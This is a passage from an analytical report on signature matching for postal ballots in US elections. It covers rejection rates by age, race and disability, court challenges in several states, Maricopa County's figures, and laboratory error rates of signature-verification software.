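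There are several plausible explanations for why younger voters' signatures are rejected more often, and the data do not show which are correct. Older voters have had decades to settle into a signature, and the medical studies that Vitale and colleagues reviewed found that signatures hold up fairly well in old age unless a particular illness affects them. A 20-year-old may have given the licensing office a signature at 16 and changed it since. Young people also move more, so a notice about a challenged signature may go to an old address. Older voters are also familiar with the procedure.

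The low rejection rate among elderly voters may understate their difficulties, since the study counts only ballots that voters sent in. It leaves out anyone who gave up voting because a stroke had made signing difficult. Voters aged 66 and over also cast about a third of the state's ballots, so even at a low rate, roughly 14,600 of their ballots ended with an uncured challenge over the ten elections.

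The age band is also wide, combining healthy 67-year-olds with 92-year-olds. If voters aged 85 and over cast a tenth of the band's ballots and counties challenged them three times as often as the rest of the band, their challenge rate would be about 1.75%. That is higher than the rate for voters aged 46 to 65, yet the band's overall rate would still be 0.7%.

Even if all of the band's mismatch rejections in general elections had fallen on that oldest tenth, they would have had 0.9% of their ballots rejected, about a third of the rate at ages 18 to 25. So the very old may well have ballots rejected for mismatches much more often than people in their late sixties, but almost certainly not more often than the young.

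California's figures are similar and also don't divide the oldest voters into narrower bands. In a 2026 dissertation, Herndon analysed the state's voter file for the 2022 general election in six age bands, the last being 65 and over. Counties rejected about 3% of signatures from voters aged 18 to 24 and about half that from those aged 25 to 34. The rate fell with each older band, to 0.13% at 65 and over. It was below 1% in nearly every county for the oldest band, but in fewer than a quarter of counties for the youngest. Both states hold dates of birth, so an analyst with the same files could easily split the top band at 75 and 85.

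Studies of other states have mostly found a similar age gap. A study of Florida that Herndon cites found that counties rejected 3.9% of ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 in 2016 and 5.4% in 2018, about eight times the rate for the oldest group. Another study found that Florida's gap remained after controlling for experience of voting by mail. A study of Georgia's 2018 election, however, found no significant difference in rejection rates for on-time ballots between voters aged 18 to 22 and those 60 and over. The size of the age gap therefore probably depends on a state's rules as well as on its voters' handwriting.

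### Estimated race

Washington does not record voters' race, so Allard and colleagues estimated it with a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method calculates the probability that a voter belongs to each racial group, based on the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the voter's neighbourhood. About 71% of Americans called Smith are White, but the method might give a Smith in a mostly Black part of Seattle a 60% probability of being Black. Errors about individuals tend to cancel out in large groups. The method cannot produce estimates for Native American voters, which is a serious gap in Washington.

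| Estimated group | Ballots challenged | Challenges cured | Rejected for mismatch, general elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.5% | 60.1% | 0.50% |
| Black | 1.8% | 51.5% | 0.79% |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 50.7% | 0.96% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 48.6% | 0.94% |

Differences in cure rates account for a good part of the gap. Counties challenged Asian voters' ballots about 1.3 times as often as White voters' ballots, and Asian voters' challenges also went uncured about 1.3 times as often, so Asian voters lost their ballots about 1.7 times as often. Cure rates also varied by place. Counties inside and outside metropolitan areas challenged the same share of ballots, 1.6%, but voters outside them cured 62.8% of challenges, compared with 57.4% inside. In California, according to research that Herndon cites, county cure rates typically run from 20% to 60%, but the rate reached 86% in one close race in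 which campaigns pressed voters for corrections.

In 2022, the Washington State Auditor published a review of ballots rejected over signatures in the 2020 general election. According to Allard and colleagues, the Auditor found that the system worked effectively and that the overall rejection rate was low, but that rejections were more common among young voters, rural voters and voters of colour. In later data covering general elections from 2020 to 2024, however, counties in metropolitan areas rejected 0.58% of ballots for mismatches, compared with 0.47% in other counties. The Auditor attributed the racial gaps to "language or cultural barriers", while acknowledging that experienced reviewers can disagree about the same signature.

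### The case for reviewer bias

Herndon, Oskooii and Rios (2025), in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?*, reject the Auditor's explanation. They sorted voters by surname and counted final rejections in Washington's six general elections from 2019 to 2024. Counties rejected 0.46% of ballots from voters with White surnames and 1.03% of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames because of mismatched signatures. In nine central counties, where more than a fifth of residents are Hispanic, the rates were 0.31% and 0.98%.

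They compare signature rejections with late-ballot rejections, which require no judgment because a ballot either met the deadline or did not. They reason that if unfamiliarity with postal voting explained the signature gap, Hispanic voters should be about as far behind on lateness. The gap in lateness was much smaller, with counties rejecting 0.37% of Hispanic voters' ballots as late, against 0.30% for voters with White surnames. They conclude that the rest of the signature gap comes from the officials who judge signatures.

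The comparison is evidence against the explanation that Hispanic voters know the rules less well, but it is much weaker evidence against other explanations. Anything that makes a person's signatures vary, or makes the one on file a poor likeness, raises mismatches without affecting when the ballot arrives. For example, a voter may have scrawled the signature on file on a licensing-office pad, or may sometimes sign with one surname and sometimes with two.

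The article's test is weak because, by its reasoning, officials must be heavily biased against young voters, which hardly anyone believes. In Washington's general elections, voters aged 18 to 25 were 28 times as likely as those aged 66 and over to have a ballot rejected for a mismatched signature, but only about three times as likely to have one rejected for lateness. Herndon's dissertation attributes young voters' high rejection rate partly to their inconsistent signatures.

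Age could also explain the ethnic gap, because Hispanic voters are younger on average and the article does not control for age. The next table applies Washington's actual rejection rates by age to two groups of voters. The older group's age mix, calculated from the University of Washington figures, is roughly that of the state's voters as a whole. The younger group's mix is invented.

| | Older group | Younger group |
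|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 25 | 7% | 20% |
| Aged 26 to 45 | 27% | 40% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 34% | 28% |
| Aged 66 or older | 32% | 12% |
| Rejected for mismatch | 0.54% | 0.95% |
| Rejected as late | 0.27% | 0.33% |

In this example, officials treat people of the same age identically, but the younger group still has 1.8 times as many ballots rejected for mismatched signatures and 1.2 times as many for lateness. The real ratios for Hispanic surnames were 2.2 and 1.2. Age alone could therefore produce most of the pattern that Herndon and colleagues attribute to bias, though how much it explains depends on the real age mix, which the article does not give.

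The article also counts rejections only after voters have had a chance to cure challenged signatures. Part of the gap between 0.46% and 1.03% must come from this step, because Hispanic voters cured 50.7% of their challenges and White voters cured 60.1%. A reviewer who wrongly challenges a signature is partly responsible for what follows, but the difference in cure rates doesn't measure how reviewers judged handwriting.

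### The signature experiments

To separate the effect of a voter's name from the voter's other characteristics, Herndon and colleagues ran an experiment in October and November 2022. They gave each of 24 volunteers in Los Angeles a name chosen at random from fifteen that sound White and nine that sound Hispanic. Each volunteer signed the name once on paper and once on a phone screen. Then 1,797 Washington residents, recruited online, decided whether to accept or reject each of the 24 pairs, which were shown with the name printed above. Every pair was genuine, so every rejection was an error.

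The judges accepted 60.5% of the pairs with White names and 55.0% of those with Hispanic names. After weighting the sample to match the state's electorate, the gap was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 5.6.

Only one volunteer signed each name, so the study cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of its signer, however many judges it uses. The 5.5-point gap is an average across nine pairs, so it could come entirely from a single volunteer with a Hispanic name who happened to produce two signatures so different that acceptance of that pair fell by about 50 points. The confidence interval reflects the number of judges but does not account for there being only 24 signers.

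The Hispanic names are also longer, averaging 14 letters compared with fewer than 12 for the White names, which gives the signatures more room to vary. Everyone was signing a name they had presumably never practised.

One further result does suggest that the names influenced the judges. Those who rated White people more warmly than immigrants accepted fewer of the Hispanic-named signatures, but this attitude made no significant difference to their treatment of White-named ones. Poorly written signatures would explain that pattern less easily. But the relationship disappeared when the researchers used the judges' feelings about Hispanic people instead of their feelings about immigrants.

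A second, better-controlled experiment in Herndon's dissertation showed 787 White undergraduates four pairs of genuine but illegible signatures from a research collection. Each pair was randomly given either a White name or a Black or Latino one, so the handwriting was the same under both. On average, students accepted the signatures about equally often under either kind of name. But students who rated their own group well above others were less likely to accept signatures under minority names and more likely to accept those under White names. The dissertation's general summary, that lay people accept White signatures more readily, therefore holds for the Washington experiment but not for this one.

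Neither group of judges worked under the same conditions as election workers. The Washington volunteers falsely rejected at least 40% of signatures, while the state's counties challenged about 1.2% of ballots for a mismatch. Nobody told the volunteers to presume that a signature was valid, and nobody reviewed their decisions. Election workers are often under time pressure, which might increase the effect of prejudice, but colleagues check their rejections. This evidence suggests that a name can influence some people who compare signatures, but it does not establish the article's stronger conclusion that evaluator bias is the main cause of the gap in real elections.

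### Race and age together

Herndon writes in the abstract that age largely drives the racial gaps in California, but the chapter on that state describes age as only a partial explanation. An appendix with rejection rates by county, age and estimated race supports the chapter's more cautious claim. The table shows the share of ballots that six large counties rejected for mismatched signatures in 2022.

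| County | White, 18–24 | Latino, 18–24 | Asian, 18–24 | White, 65+ | Latino, 65+ | Asian, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.30% | 1.28% | 1.09% | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| Orange | 3.93% | 3.50% | 3.83% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.57% |
| San Diego | 3.49% | 3.57% | 2.72% | 0.11% | 0.26% | 0.34% |
| Riverside | 3.31% | 3.25% | 3.16% | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.37% |
| San Bernardino | 2.80% | 2.82% | 2.88% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.36% |
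| Fresno | 4.04% | 3.78% | 3.69% | 0.14% | 0.27% | 0.60% |

Among young voters in these counties, the gap in rejection rates between White voters and Latino or Asian voters is close to zero and sometimes reversed. There are exceptions, such as Santa Clara County, which rejected 1.47% of young Latino voters' ballots for mismatched signatures, compared with 0.96% for young White voters. Among voters 65 and over, counties rejected Latino voters' signatures about twice as often as White voters', and Asian voters' signatures two to five times as often.

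Simple prejudice against foreign-sounding names should affect a 20-year-old Nguyen or Hernandez as much as a 70-year-old one, so a gap that appears mainly in old age suggests a cause that older members of these groups are more likely to share. Immigration is an obvious candidate because older Asian and Latino Californians are more likely than younger ones to have grown up and learned to write abroad. Their signatures may match less well because they are non-native writers, but they may equally have had trouble with an English-language notice. The file records only final rejections, not who received a notice and failed to answer it, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

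Every older group in the table had a smaller share of its ballots rejected for signature mismatches than any young group. The highest rate among older groups was 0.60%, for Asian voters in Fresno County, and the lowest among young groups was 1.09%, for Asian voters in Los Angeles County.

### Non-native writers and the language of the ballot

No large data set records the script in which a voter first learned to write. Two older Californian studies come closest. The California Civic Engagement Project's 2014 brief, as summarised by Allard and colleagues, found higher rejection rates in the 2012 general election among voters who had chosen ballot materials in a language other than English. In 2017 the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice reported that Asian Americans in California had higher than average rejection rates for postal ballots. It identified them by lists of ethnic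 names, a technique Herndon criticises for forcing each person into a single category.

The finding on ballot language covers all rejections, including those of late and unsigned ballots, and Allard and colleagues do not report its size. It is equally consistent with non-native writers' signatures failing more often and with people misunderstanding instructions.

Surnames are an even worse guide to whether a voter first learned to write in another script. Spanish uses the same alphabet as English, so the 1.03% rejection rate for Hispanic surnames in Washington is not evidence about people who changed alphabets. The category "Asian" combines speakers of languages written in other scripts, such as Chinese, Korean and Hindi, with speakers of Vietnamese and Tagalog, which use Latin letters. It also includes people born in California who have only ever written English. Many Filipinos have Spanish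 surnames, so a method based on names may count them as Hispanic. An immigrant who learned to write in Russian or Arabic may be counted as White, and a woman who takes her husband's surname may change category.

Ballot language is the better proxy because the voter chose it, although many people who first wrote in Chinese or Khmer are content to vote in English. It could also help separate the effect of script from that of language. Voters who ask for Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese or Tagalog materials may all struggle with English notices, but only Chinese and Korean don't use the Latin alphabet. If, among voters of the same age in the same county, the Chinese and Korean groups had more ballots rejected for signature mismatches but no more for lateness, handwriting would be the likelier cause. California's voter file has the rejection reasons and language preferences needed for this comparison.

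### Software and staff in the same records

Washington law lets counties use automated signature verification if the Secretary of State approves the product. Herndon and colleagues know of only one county that does so, Pierce County, which includes Tacoma. The age and race gaps in Washington's figures therefore come overwhelmingly from human review and the cure process. Neither study reports Pierce County separately, so they don't show whether its software widened or narrowed those gaps.

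California's rejection records are harder to interpret because they do not identify which counties use software for the first comparison, as many large ones do. San Bernardino, which uses software, had figures much like neighbouring Riverside's in 2022. This is weak evidence without knowing what Riverside used or where either county set its threshold.

Rejection rates vary widely between counties. In a 2025 election, Los Angeles County rejected 0.36% of ballots for mismatched signatures and Fresno County 2%. Herndon calculates that at Fresno's rate, Los Angeles would have rejected about 43,000 ballots instead of about 8,000. Herndon suggests strict software, thin training and weak efforts to help voters fix signature problems as possible causes, but the dissertation does not test any of them. Washington's counties differ nearly as much, though they use hardly any software. Yakima County rejected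 0.39% of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames for mismatches, a lower rate than Adams County's 0.70% for voters with White surnames.

The public files do not show which decisions came from the software and which from reviewers. They record that a county rejected a ballot for its signature and, in Washington, whether it first issued a challenge. They do not record whether software or a person first doubted the signature, what score the software gave, or how many genuine signatures it flagged that staff then accepted. In California, staff must make the final decision to reject, so the files omit any false rejection by the software that a reviewer corrected. If a program wrongly flagged twice as many 80-year-olds as 40-year-olds and staff caught every mistake, the published rejection rates would be the same as if it had treated both groups alike.

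## Voters with disabilities and the right to correct a rejected signature

Voter files seldom record disability, so they can't show how often counties reject the signatures of blind voters or people with a tremor, as they can for voters grouped by age or estimated race. *Voting by Mail* (Baumeister, Quesenbery and Laskowski, 2023) reviews the research on signature checks and disability for NIST and the Center for Civic Design, a nonprofit that works on voting materials. It gives no rejection rate for disabled voters and cites no state that records disability alongside rejected ballots. The evidence is mainly an analysis of what signing requires, sworn statements by individual voters and a few indirect figures.

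Lisa Schur and Doug Kruse of Rutgers University, whom Baumeister and colleagues cite, found that turnout was lower among people with disabilities than among other people, by 7.3 percentage points in 2008 and 3.6 points in 2020. Their figures come from a census survey that asks people whether they voted. Someone who never learned that the county had rejected their ballot would probably answer yes, so the gap is weak evidence about rejections.

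### Why some people cannot repeat a signature

Baumeister and colleagues break signing down into separate tasks and identify who may struggle with each.

| Task | Blind or low vision | Limited manual dexterity | Cognitive disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a pen | | Yes | |
| Finding where to sign | Yes | | Yes |
| Signing inside a small box | Yes | Yes | |
| Drawing the letters | Yes | Yes | |
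| Signing the same way each time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Signature matching requires voters to sign much as they did before, which is difficult for all three groups. A blind person may have a steady hand but cannot see whether today's signature resembles the last one. People who communicate through assistive technology, such as a breath-controlled device, may not use a pen. In 2022, about half the states offered accessible postal voting, which lets a voter mark the ballot on a computer with a screen reader or similar equipment. In most of these states the voter must still print the ballot, sign the return envelope or a form by hand, and post it.

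The value of a new reference sample also depends on whether a signature has changed once or varies all the time. Two Californians in a 2024 lawsuit illustrate the difference. Sam Saiu, 77, last updated his voter registration in 1987 and developed arthritis and hand tremors in 2021. A newer sample might help him if his signature has settled. Juan Parrino, 70, has Parkinson's disease, and his signature varies "from one moment to the next", according to the California Alliance for Retired Americans' *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate*. A single new sample would help him much less.

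Baumeister and colleagues recommend keeping several signatures for each voter, ideally made on different devices, and accepting signatures written outside the box. New residents will have fewer signatures on file, which puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage. They also recommend using software for the first comparison, because it applies the same criteria to every pair of signatures, and having reviewers from both parties check whatever it flags. They did not test how software treats disabled voters' signatures. Software would help those voters only where it accepted a genuine signature that a person would have rejected.

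### How a voter corrects a rejection

In the 2020 general election, 31 states and the District of Columbia compared signatures, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project in *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021). Twenty-nine states let voters correct a missing or mismatched signature, some of them only for the pandemic. Others, including Texas, Mississippi and Tennessee, rejected the ballot without giving the voter a chance to fix it.

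*The Secretary's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court filing by Colorado's Secretary of State, describes how the state checks signatures on ballot envelopes. An election judge, a citizen who works at the ballot count, compares the signature on the envelope with those on file and accepts it if the voter "more likely than not" signed it. If the first judge sees a mismatch, two judges from different parties review the signature together. The county challenges the ballot only if both also see a mismatch.

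The county clerk then posts the voter a letter and a form. The voter signs the form and returns it with a copy of an identity document, by post or through a text-message service called TXT2Cure. The form also has a box for voters who did not return the ballot themselves. If the county receives nothing in time, it does not count the ballot and refers the case to the district attorney.

Other places require different proof. The table compares Colorado's rules with California's, as the 2024 petition describes them, and with those of Maricopa County, Arizona, as the news site Votebeat described them before the 2024 election.

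| | Colorado | California | Maricopa County |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the office tells the voter | Letter; some voters also get an email, text or call | Letter, plus phone or email if on file | Letter, or a call close to the election; three attempts |
| When it must do so | Within 3 days, and by 2 days after election day | By the next business day, and at least 8 days before certification | As soon as a manager confirms the mismatch |
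| Voter's deadline | 8 days after election day | 2 days before certification, which is due within 30 days of the election | 5 days after election day |
| Proof | Signed form and copy of identification | A newly signed statement, which officials compare with the file | Confirmation by phone, by text or in person |

California allows the most time, but the proof it requires, a new signature, is the hardest for a person with an unstable signature. Officials judge the new signature by the same procedure as the first, and a voter who fails again has no further appeal. Whatever made the first signature differ from the one on file, such as Parkinson's, is still present at the second attempt. Parrino and Saiu both feared being rejected twice in this way in future elections, though the petition reports no past rejection for either man.

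Colorado asks for identification, which does not depend on handwriting but creates other difficulties. Randy Eichner has ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. He could not cure his ballot because his only identification had expired, according to the *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) by the Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' group that sued the state. The state responded to such cases by saying that it accepts 13 kinds of identification, including some it does not issue.

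Postal delays can prevent voters from correcting a rejected signature in time under any system that relies on letters. When Votebeat and the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting wrote to 1,798 Maricopa voters, only about half of the letters arrived within five days. If a Colorado clerk sends a notice on the last permitted day, the voter has six days to receive it and respond. Text messages are quicker, but only about half of Colorado's voters had signed up for electronic ballot tracking. Counties that phone any challenged voter must phone all of them, so many phone none. A printed letter is also a poor way to reach a blind person who lives alone.

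Confirming a signature by phone can fail. Asim Dietrich, a disability rights lawyer in Maricopa County whose muscular dystrophy has weakened his hands, called to confirm a flagged signature. He knew the system well enough to check days later, found no record of his call, and had to call again.

Language can be a barrier both when a signature is reviewed and when a voter tries to correct a rejection. California's regulations allow, but do not require, reviewers to consider a voter's primary language when they judge a signature. Federal law requires some counties to translate election notices, but only into Spanish and into Asian, Native American and Alaska Native languages, so a voter who reads only Russian or Arabic has no federal right to a translated notice. The lower cure rates among Asian and Hispanic voters in Washington are consistent with a language problem. One way to test for it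 would be to compare cure rates in counties that translate their notices with those in similar counties that do not.

Some voters receive the notice in time and do not respond. According to Colorado, these included Pamela Zimmerman, who has a tremor in both hands, and Abby Ferry, who is legally blind and had ballots rejected in more than one election. The state argued that a ballot was not wrongly rejected if the voter chose not to cure it. But a voter's failure to respond is not evidence of who signed the envelope. Several voters told the court that they learned of the problem only after the result was known, when curing the ballot seemed pointless.

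### New Hampshire and California

The New Hampshire case *Saucedo v. Gardner* was an early success for voters who had been given no chance to respond. Three people sued the Secretary of State after the state rejected their absentee ballots in November 2016. One of them, Mary Saucedo, was in her nineties and legally blind. Local officials called moderators, rather than software, compared the signature on the ballot envelope with the one on the voter's application for an absentee ballot. The law exempted voters who had received help because of blindness or disability, but the state still rejected Saucedo's ballot.

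Moderators had no training in handwriting, and nobody could review their decisions. They rejected roughly 275 ballots for mismatched signatures in that election. The plaintiffs' expert, forensic document examiner Linton Mohammed, testified that laypeople often mistake normal variation in one person's signature for the work of a second writer. His evidence showed why errors were likely, but it could not establish how many of the rejections were mistaken because the state never asked the voters. In August 2018 Judge Landya McCafferty ruled that the procedure denied voters due process and stopped the state from using it.

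The Denver District Court's *Order on Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists rulings against signature checks in Georgia, Indiana and North Dakota that gave voters no notice or chance to fix a rejected signature, and rulings upholding checks in Ohio and Maine that gave them both. A federal appeals court upheld Texas's system even though it provided neither. The Denver court concluded that judges rarely strike down signature checks when voters have a chance to respond. Under this approach, a state can usually defend its system without showing how accurately its reviewers or software match signatures.

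California reached the same remedy a few months before New Hampshire. In 2017 a voter and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged a law that let counties reject a ballot without telling the voter. In *La Follette v. Padilla*, decided in March 2018, a state court accepted an estimate that counties had rejected between 33,000 and 45,000 ballots for mismatches in November 2016. It barred further rejections unless counties notified the voter and gave them a chance to correct the problem before certification. The legislature responded that year by passing the Every Vote Counts Act, which created the signed statement that California still uses.

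The retirees' alliance and its two members argued in June 2024 that this remedy had failed. They said counties rejected 0.194% of postal ballots for mismatches in 2014, 0.311% in 2020 and 0.486% in 2022. These figures make the trend look worse than it was. A footnote in the petition puts mismatch rejections in 2016 at 47,817, close to the number in 2020, when many more people voted by post, so the rate must have been higher in 2016, before the new law, than in 2020. Young people and others new to postal voting may also have contributed to the later rise, because California now sends every registered voter a ballot.

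The petition rests on a clause in the state constitution that guarantees that every lawfully cast vote will be counted. The plaintiffs argued that a voter who signs in their own handwriting has obeyed the law, even if officials think the signature looks wrong. They asked the court to end signature matching altogether, and said the alliance's members, who are between 55 and 90, were especially likely to have their signatures falsely rejected. That is plausible for members with Parkinson's or arthritis, but according to California's figures, its oldest voters had far fewer ballots rejected for mismatches than its youngest.

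The petition helps fill a gap in California's rejection records by listing Fresno, Los Angeles, Riverside and San Diego among the counties that have adopted signature-matching software, although their vendors and procedures differ. Riverside may therefore have resembled San Bernardino in 2022 because both counties used software. Software use alone does not explain the wide gap between the rejection rates of Los Angeles and Fresno, since both have adopted it.

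### Colorado's disputed error rate

*Vet Voice Foundation v. Griswold* came closest to a trial on the accuracy of signature matching itself. The Vet Voice Foundation and several voters sued Colorado's Secretary of State in 2022, arguing that signature matching violated the state constitution. Both sides accepted that voters had cast more than 17 million postal ballots since 2018, that counties had initially rejected nearly 150,000 of them for mismatched signatures, and that voters had cured over 50,000 of those.

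In the 2020 general election, voters cured 16,319 of 38,220 initial rejections, which the plaintiffs called an error rate of nearly 43%. That figure is the share of rejections that voters showed to be false, not the share of genuine signatures that the judges rejected. The state objected that a cured ballot is counted and so is not an error, but the judges' first decision was still wrong.

The agreed figures suggest that counties falsely rejected roughly 0.3% of genuine signatures if the only genuine ballots among those rejected were the ones later cured, and roughly 0.9% if all the rejected ballots were genuine. After cures, about 0.6% of all ballots went uncounted. The state's filing put this at 0.05%, which the court noted appeared to be a mathematical error.

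The true figure is probably nearer the upper end. In three counties for which the plaintiffs had figures, 30 of the 9,282 voters with rejected signatures ticked the box saying they had not returned the ballot. Many of the others never replied. If a third of the voters replied, as the statewide cure figures suggest, about 1% of those who replied said they had not returned the ballot. The share of ballots signed by somebody else might be higher among voters who did not reply, but some of the 30 cases appear to have been innocent mix-ups.

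Several experts gave evidence:

- Maxwell Palmer, for the plaintiffs, found that counties in 2020 were over 13 times as likely to reject ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 as from those over 40. Voters whose ballots went uncured in 2020 were also less likely to vote in 2022, although these voters may have been less committed to voting in the first place.
- Michael Herron, also for the plaintiffs, found only two confirmed frauds involving ballot signatures between 2018 and 2022. Officials caught one because the ballot had no signature. In the other, a woman forged her son's signature and the check did not stop her.
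- Robert Stein, for the state, argued that signature checks deter fraud and support public confidence. Few detected frauds would be expected if deterrence worked, so Herron's count does not disprove this.
- Aleksandr Aravkin, for the state, found the differences between counties negligible after accounting for other variables. Palmer considered them considerable.

Nobody produced a measured error rate for the election judges. The state acknowledged that it had not analysed how many of the challenged ballots came from the rightful voter. The handwriting experts disagreed over whether election judges could compare signatures reliably.

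The argument concerned human judges and hardly touched on software, although Colorado law allows a device to make the first comparison. Palmer found that Adams County rejected about 1.25% of ballots in the 2020 general election and Douglas County about 0.25%, with nearly the same number of ballots. Reuters had listed both as users of signature software that year. Counties using the same kind of tool can therefore have very different rejection rates, but the case did not establish whether Adams's settings, judges or voters caused the difference.

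On 12 January 2024 Judge J. Eric Elliff refused to decide the case without a trial. He considered the proportion of uncounted ballots low and the burden of curing one relatively light. He also noted that neither side had shown whether the uncured ballots had been wrongly rejected. A week later the court allowed the plaintiffs to appeal. The parties agreed to dismiss the suit on 9 June, according to Democracy Docket's *Colorado Signature Matching Challenge*, so no judge weighed the competing evidence on accuracy at trial.

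### Maricopa County

Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, rejected 586 ballots for mismatched signatures in the 2020 presidential election and 1,798 in the 2022 midterm. Between the two elections, Stephen Richer, a Republican, became county recorder and faced criticism of the process from within his own party. He gave reviewers three reference signatures instead of one, added training and further checks, and switched off the county's software after some Republicans objected to it.

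According to Votebeat's figures, workers initially flagged just over 1% of signatures as mismatched in both elections. The larger change came afterwards, in the effort to reach voters. The figures do not support the idea that people rejected more signatures than the software had, or that stricter reviewers found more mismatches.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots flagged, mismatched or unsigned | about 26,000 | about 18,500 |
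| Cured | about 24,000 (92%) | about 15,500 (84%) |
| Most staff working on cures | 40 | 5 or 6 |
| Finally rejected for mismatch | 586 | 1,798 |

The county changed several things at once, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the software. More reference samples should have reduced false rejections, while stricter instructions might have increased them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. But the share of signatures flagged did not rise, so it can't explain the rise in final rejections. Richer would have preferred machines, which he described in 2022 as free of bias, sleepiness and hunger.

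Votebeat and its partner also asked the rejected voters what had happened, which counties rarely do. Two said that their mother or daughter had signed for them with permission, so the county had correctly detected a different writer. About half remembered hearing from the county. Some thought the problem had been solved or had not known about it. Only 15 voters replied, too few to estimate an error rate, but their answers show that the 1,798 rejections included both genuine mismatches and errors.

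Voters aged 18 to 24 accounted for about 36% of the rejections for mismatched signatures and 9% of registered voters. The reporters also saw older voters' signatures that had plainly changed with age. About three in four Arizonans who had registered in the previous three years had signed an electronic pad at a licensing office, and many new voters had no other signature on file.

After the November 2026 election, Thomas Galvin, a Republican county supervisor, said that the office of the new recorder, Justin Heap, had rejected 6,089 ballots for signature problems, compared with roughly 1,800 in 2022 with similar turnout. Focal News' *Maricopa County Certifies Election After Record-Setting Count* (2026) reported that Heap was not at the certification meeting to answer questions. At a separate briefing, he said the higher figure showed that his office was now checking signatures properly. "It's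 because they don't match," he said. Another Republican supervisor, Mark Stewart, said some bad signatures might have slipped through in 2022.

The comparison may exaggerate the increase. The 2022 figure of 1,798 covers only mismatches, and the county also rejected 1,299 unsigned ballots that year. If the 6,089 includes unsigned ballots, rejections roughly doubled instead of more than tripling. Heap's explanation also does not show how many of the rejected signatures were genuine. The numbers of ballots first flagged and later cured would show whether the change came from reviewers or, as in 2022, from the effort to reach voters. In the Focal News account, neither Heap nor the supervisors attributed the rise to software.

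### Proving identity without a matching signature

Arizona voters who dropped off a postal ballot on election day that November could also show identification and skip signature matching. More than 75,000 did so, about a quarter of those who returned ballots that way, according to *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?* (Hupka, 2026). This protects people with tremors and people who now sign in a different script, provided they can get to a polling place. It does not help someone like Parrino, who sometimes cannot leave home.

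A signature stamp is easier to use at home. California accepts one in place of a signature, and Baumeister and colleagues recommend letting disabled voters register a stamp or another consistent mark. A stamp makes the same impression each time, which removes the variation, but a match proves only that somebody had the stamp. A handwritten X is easier to make than a name but gives a reviewer or a program very little to compare.

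Georgia and Texas ask postal voters for an identification number. A number does not change with illness or depend on an alphabet, but a voter can copy it wrongly or give a different number from the one on file. Votebeat cites a 2021 Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis that found that states requiring both a signature and identification generally rejected more ballots. Little research compares numbers directly with signatures. In 2022, Arizona voters narrowly rejected a proposal to require numbers.

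Some states do not compare signatures. Vermont, which sends ballots to all its voters, counted 370,968 votes in the 2020 general election and referred seven possible fraud cases to its attorney general, none of which involved a forged ballot signature. The Vet Voice Foundation offered this as evidence that matching is unnecessary. Colorado replied that Vermont is only one state, and that the other six states the plaintiffs named do not send every voter a ballot.

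Baumeister and colleagues favour offering several methods, because no single one suits every disability. A blind voter might use a physical security key and a code, while a voter with a tremor might prefer face recognition. A few states already let voters correct a rejected signature through private companies that verify identity remotely. Voters then don't have to sign again, but they need a suitable device and must give a company their data, and face matching may wrongly reject them.

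## Laboratory tests of signature and handwriting matching by script, age and illness

County records show which signatures reviewers rejected, but seldom who wrote them. Researchers who collect their own signatures know which are genuine, so they can count false rejections directly. Their tests are technology evaluations of research prototypes, not of the products election offices buy.

### How a signature test works

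Most of the research uses a few shared collections. Volunteers supply genuine signatures, and other people study them and produce imitations called skilled forgeries.

| Collection | Writing | Signers | Genuine signatures each | Forgeries each | Signing period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | English | 55 | 24 | 24 | 20 minutes apart |
| GPDS300 | Western | 300 | 24 | 30 | One day |
| MCYT-75 | Spanish | 75 | 15 | 15 | Unknown |
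| BHSig260 | Bengali | 100 | 24 | 30 | One day |
| BHSig260 | Hindi | 160 | 24 | 30 | One day |
| UTSig | Persian | 115 | 27 | 42 | Three days |
| HanSig | Chinese | 238 | 20 for each name | 20 for each name | Unknown |

Huang and Lu (2023), in *Multiscale Feature Learning Using Co-Tuplet Loss for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, built the HanSig signature dataset from invented names rather than the signers' own. They generated 885 plausible Chinese names and asked volunteers to practise them before signing in neat, normal and stylish versions. Another collection, GPDS Synthetic, is computer-generated and has thousands of imaginary signers.

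De Moura, Sabourin and Cruz (2026), in *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification*, follow the usual procedure of training a program on some of the signers in a collection and testing it on the others. For each test signer, they pick between one and twelve genuine signatures at random as reference samples, then test the program on other genuine signatures and an equal number of skilled forgeries. A neural network turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The program takes the difference on each number between a reference signature and the signature being tested, and a classifier determines whether the differences look like those between two signatures by one person. The same classifier is used for every signer, which an election office needs because it cannot train a separate program for each voter.

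Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal. At an equal error rate of 10%, the program rejects a tenth of the genuine signatures and accepts a tenth of the forgeries. The table gives the rates that de Moura and colleagues measured with standard training. "Many" references means twelve for CEDAR and GPDS Synthetic and ten for MCYT-75.

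| Collection | One reference, shared threshold | Many references, shared threshold | One reference, personal thresholds | Many references, personal thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 19.6% | 12.9% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| GPDS Synthetic | 15.5% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| MCYT-75 | 19.1% | 9.3% | 13.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers set personal thresholds by finding the best cut-off for each signer from the test results. No election office could do this, because it has no forgeries of each voter's signature to learn from. The shared threshold is the realistic one, and in most of these comparisons it produces 1.5 to nearly 3 times as many errors as personal thresholds.

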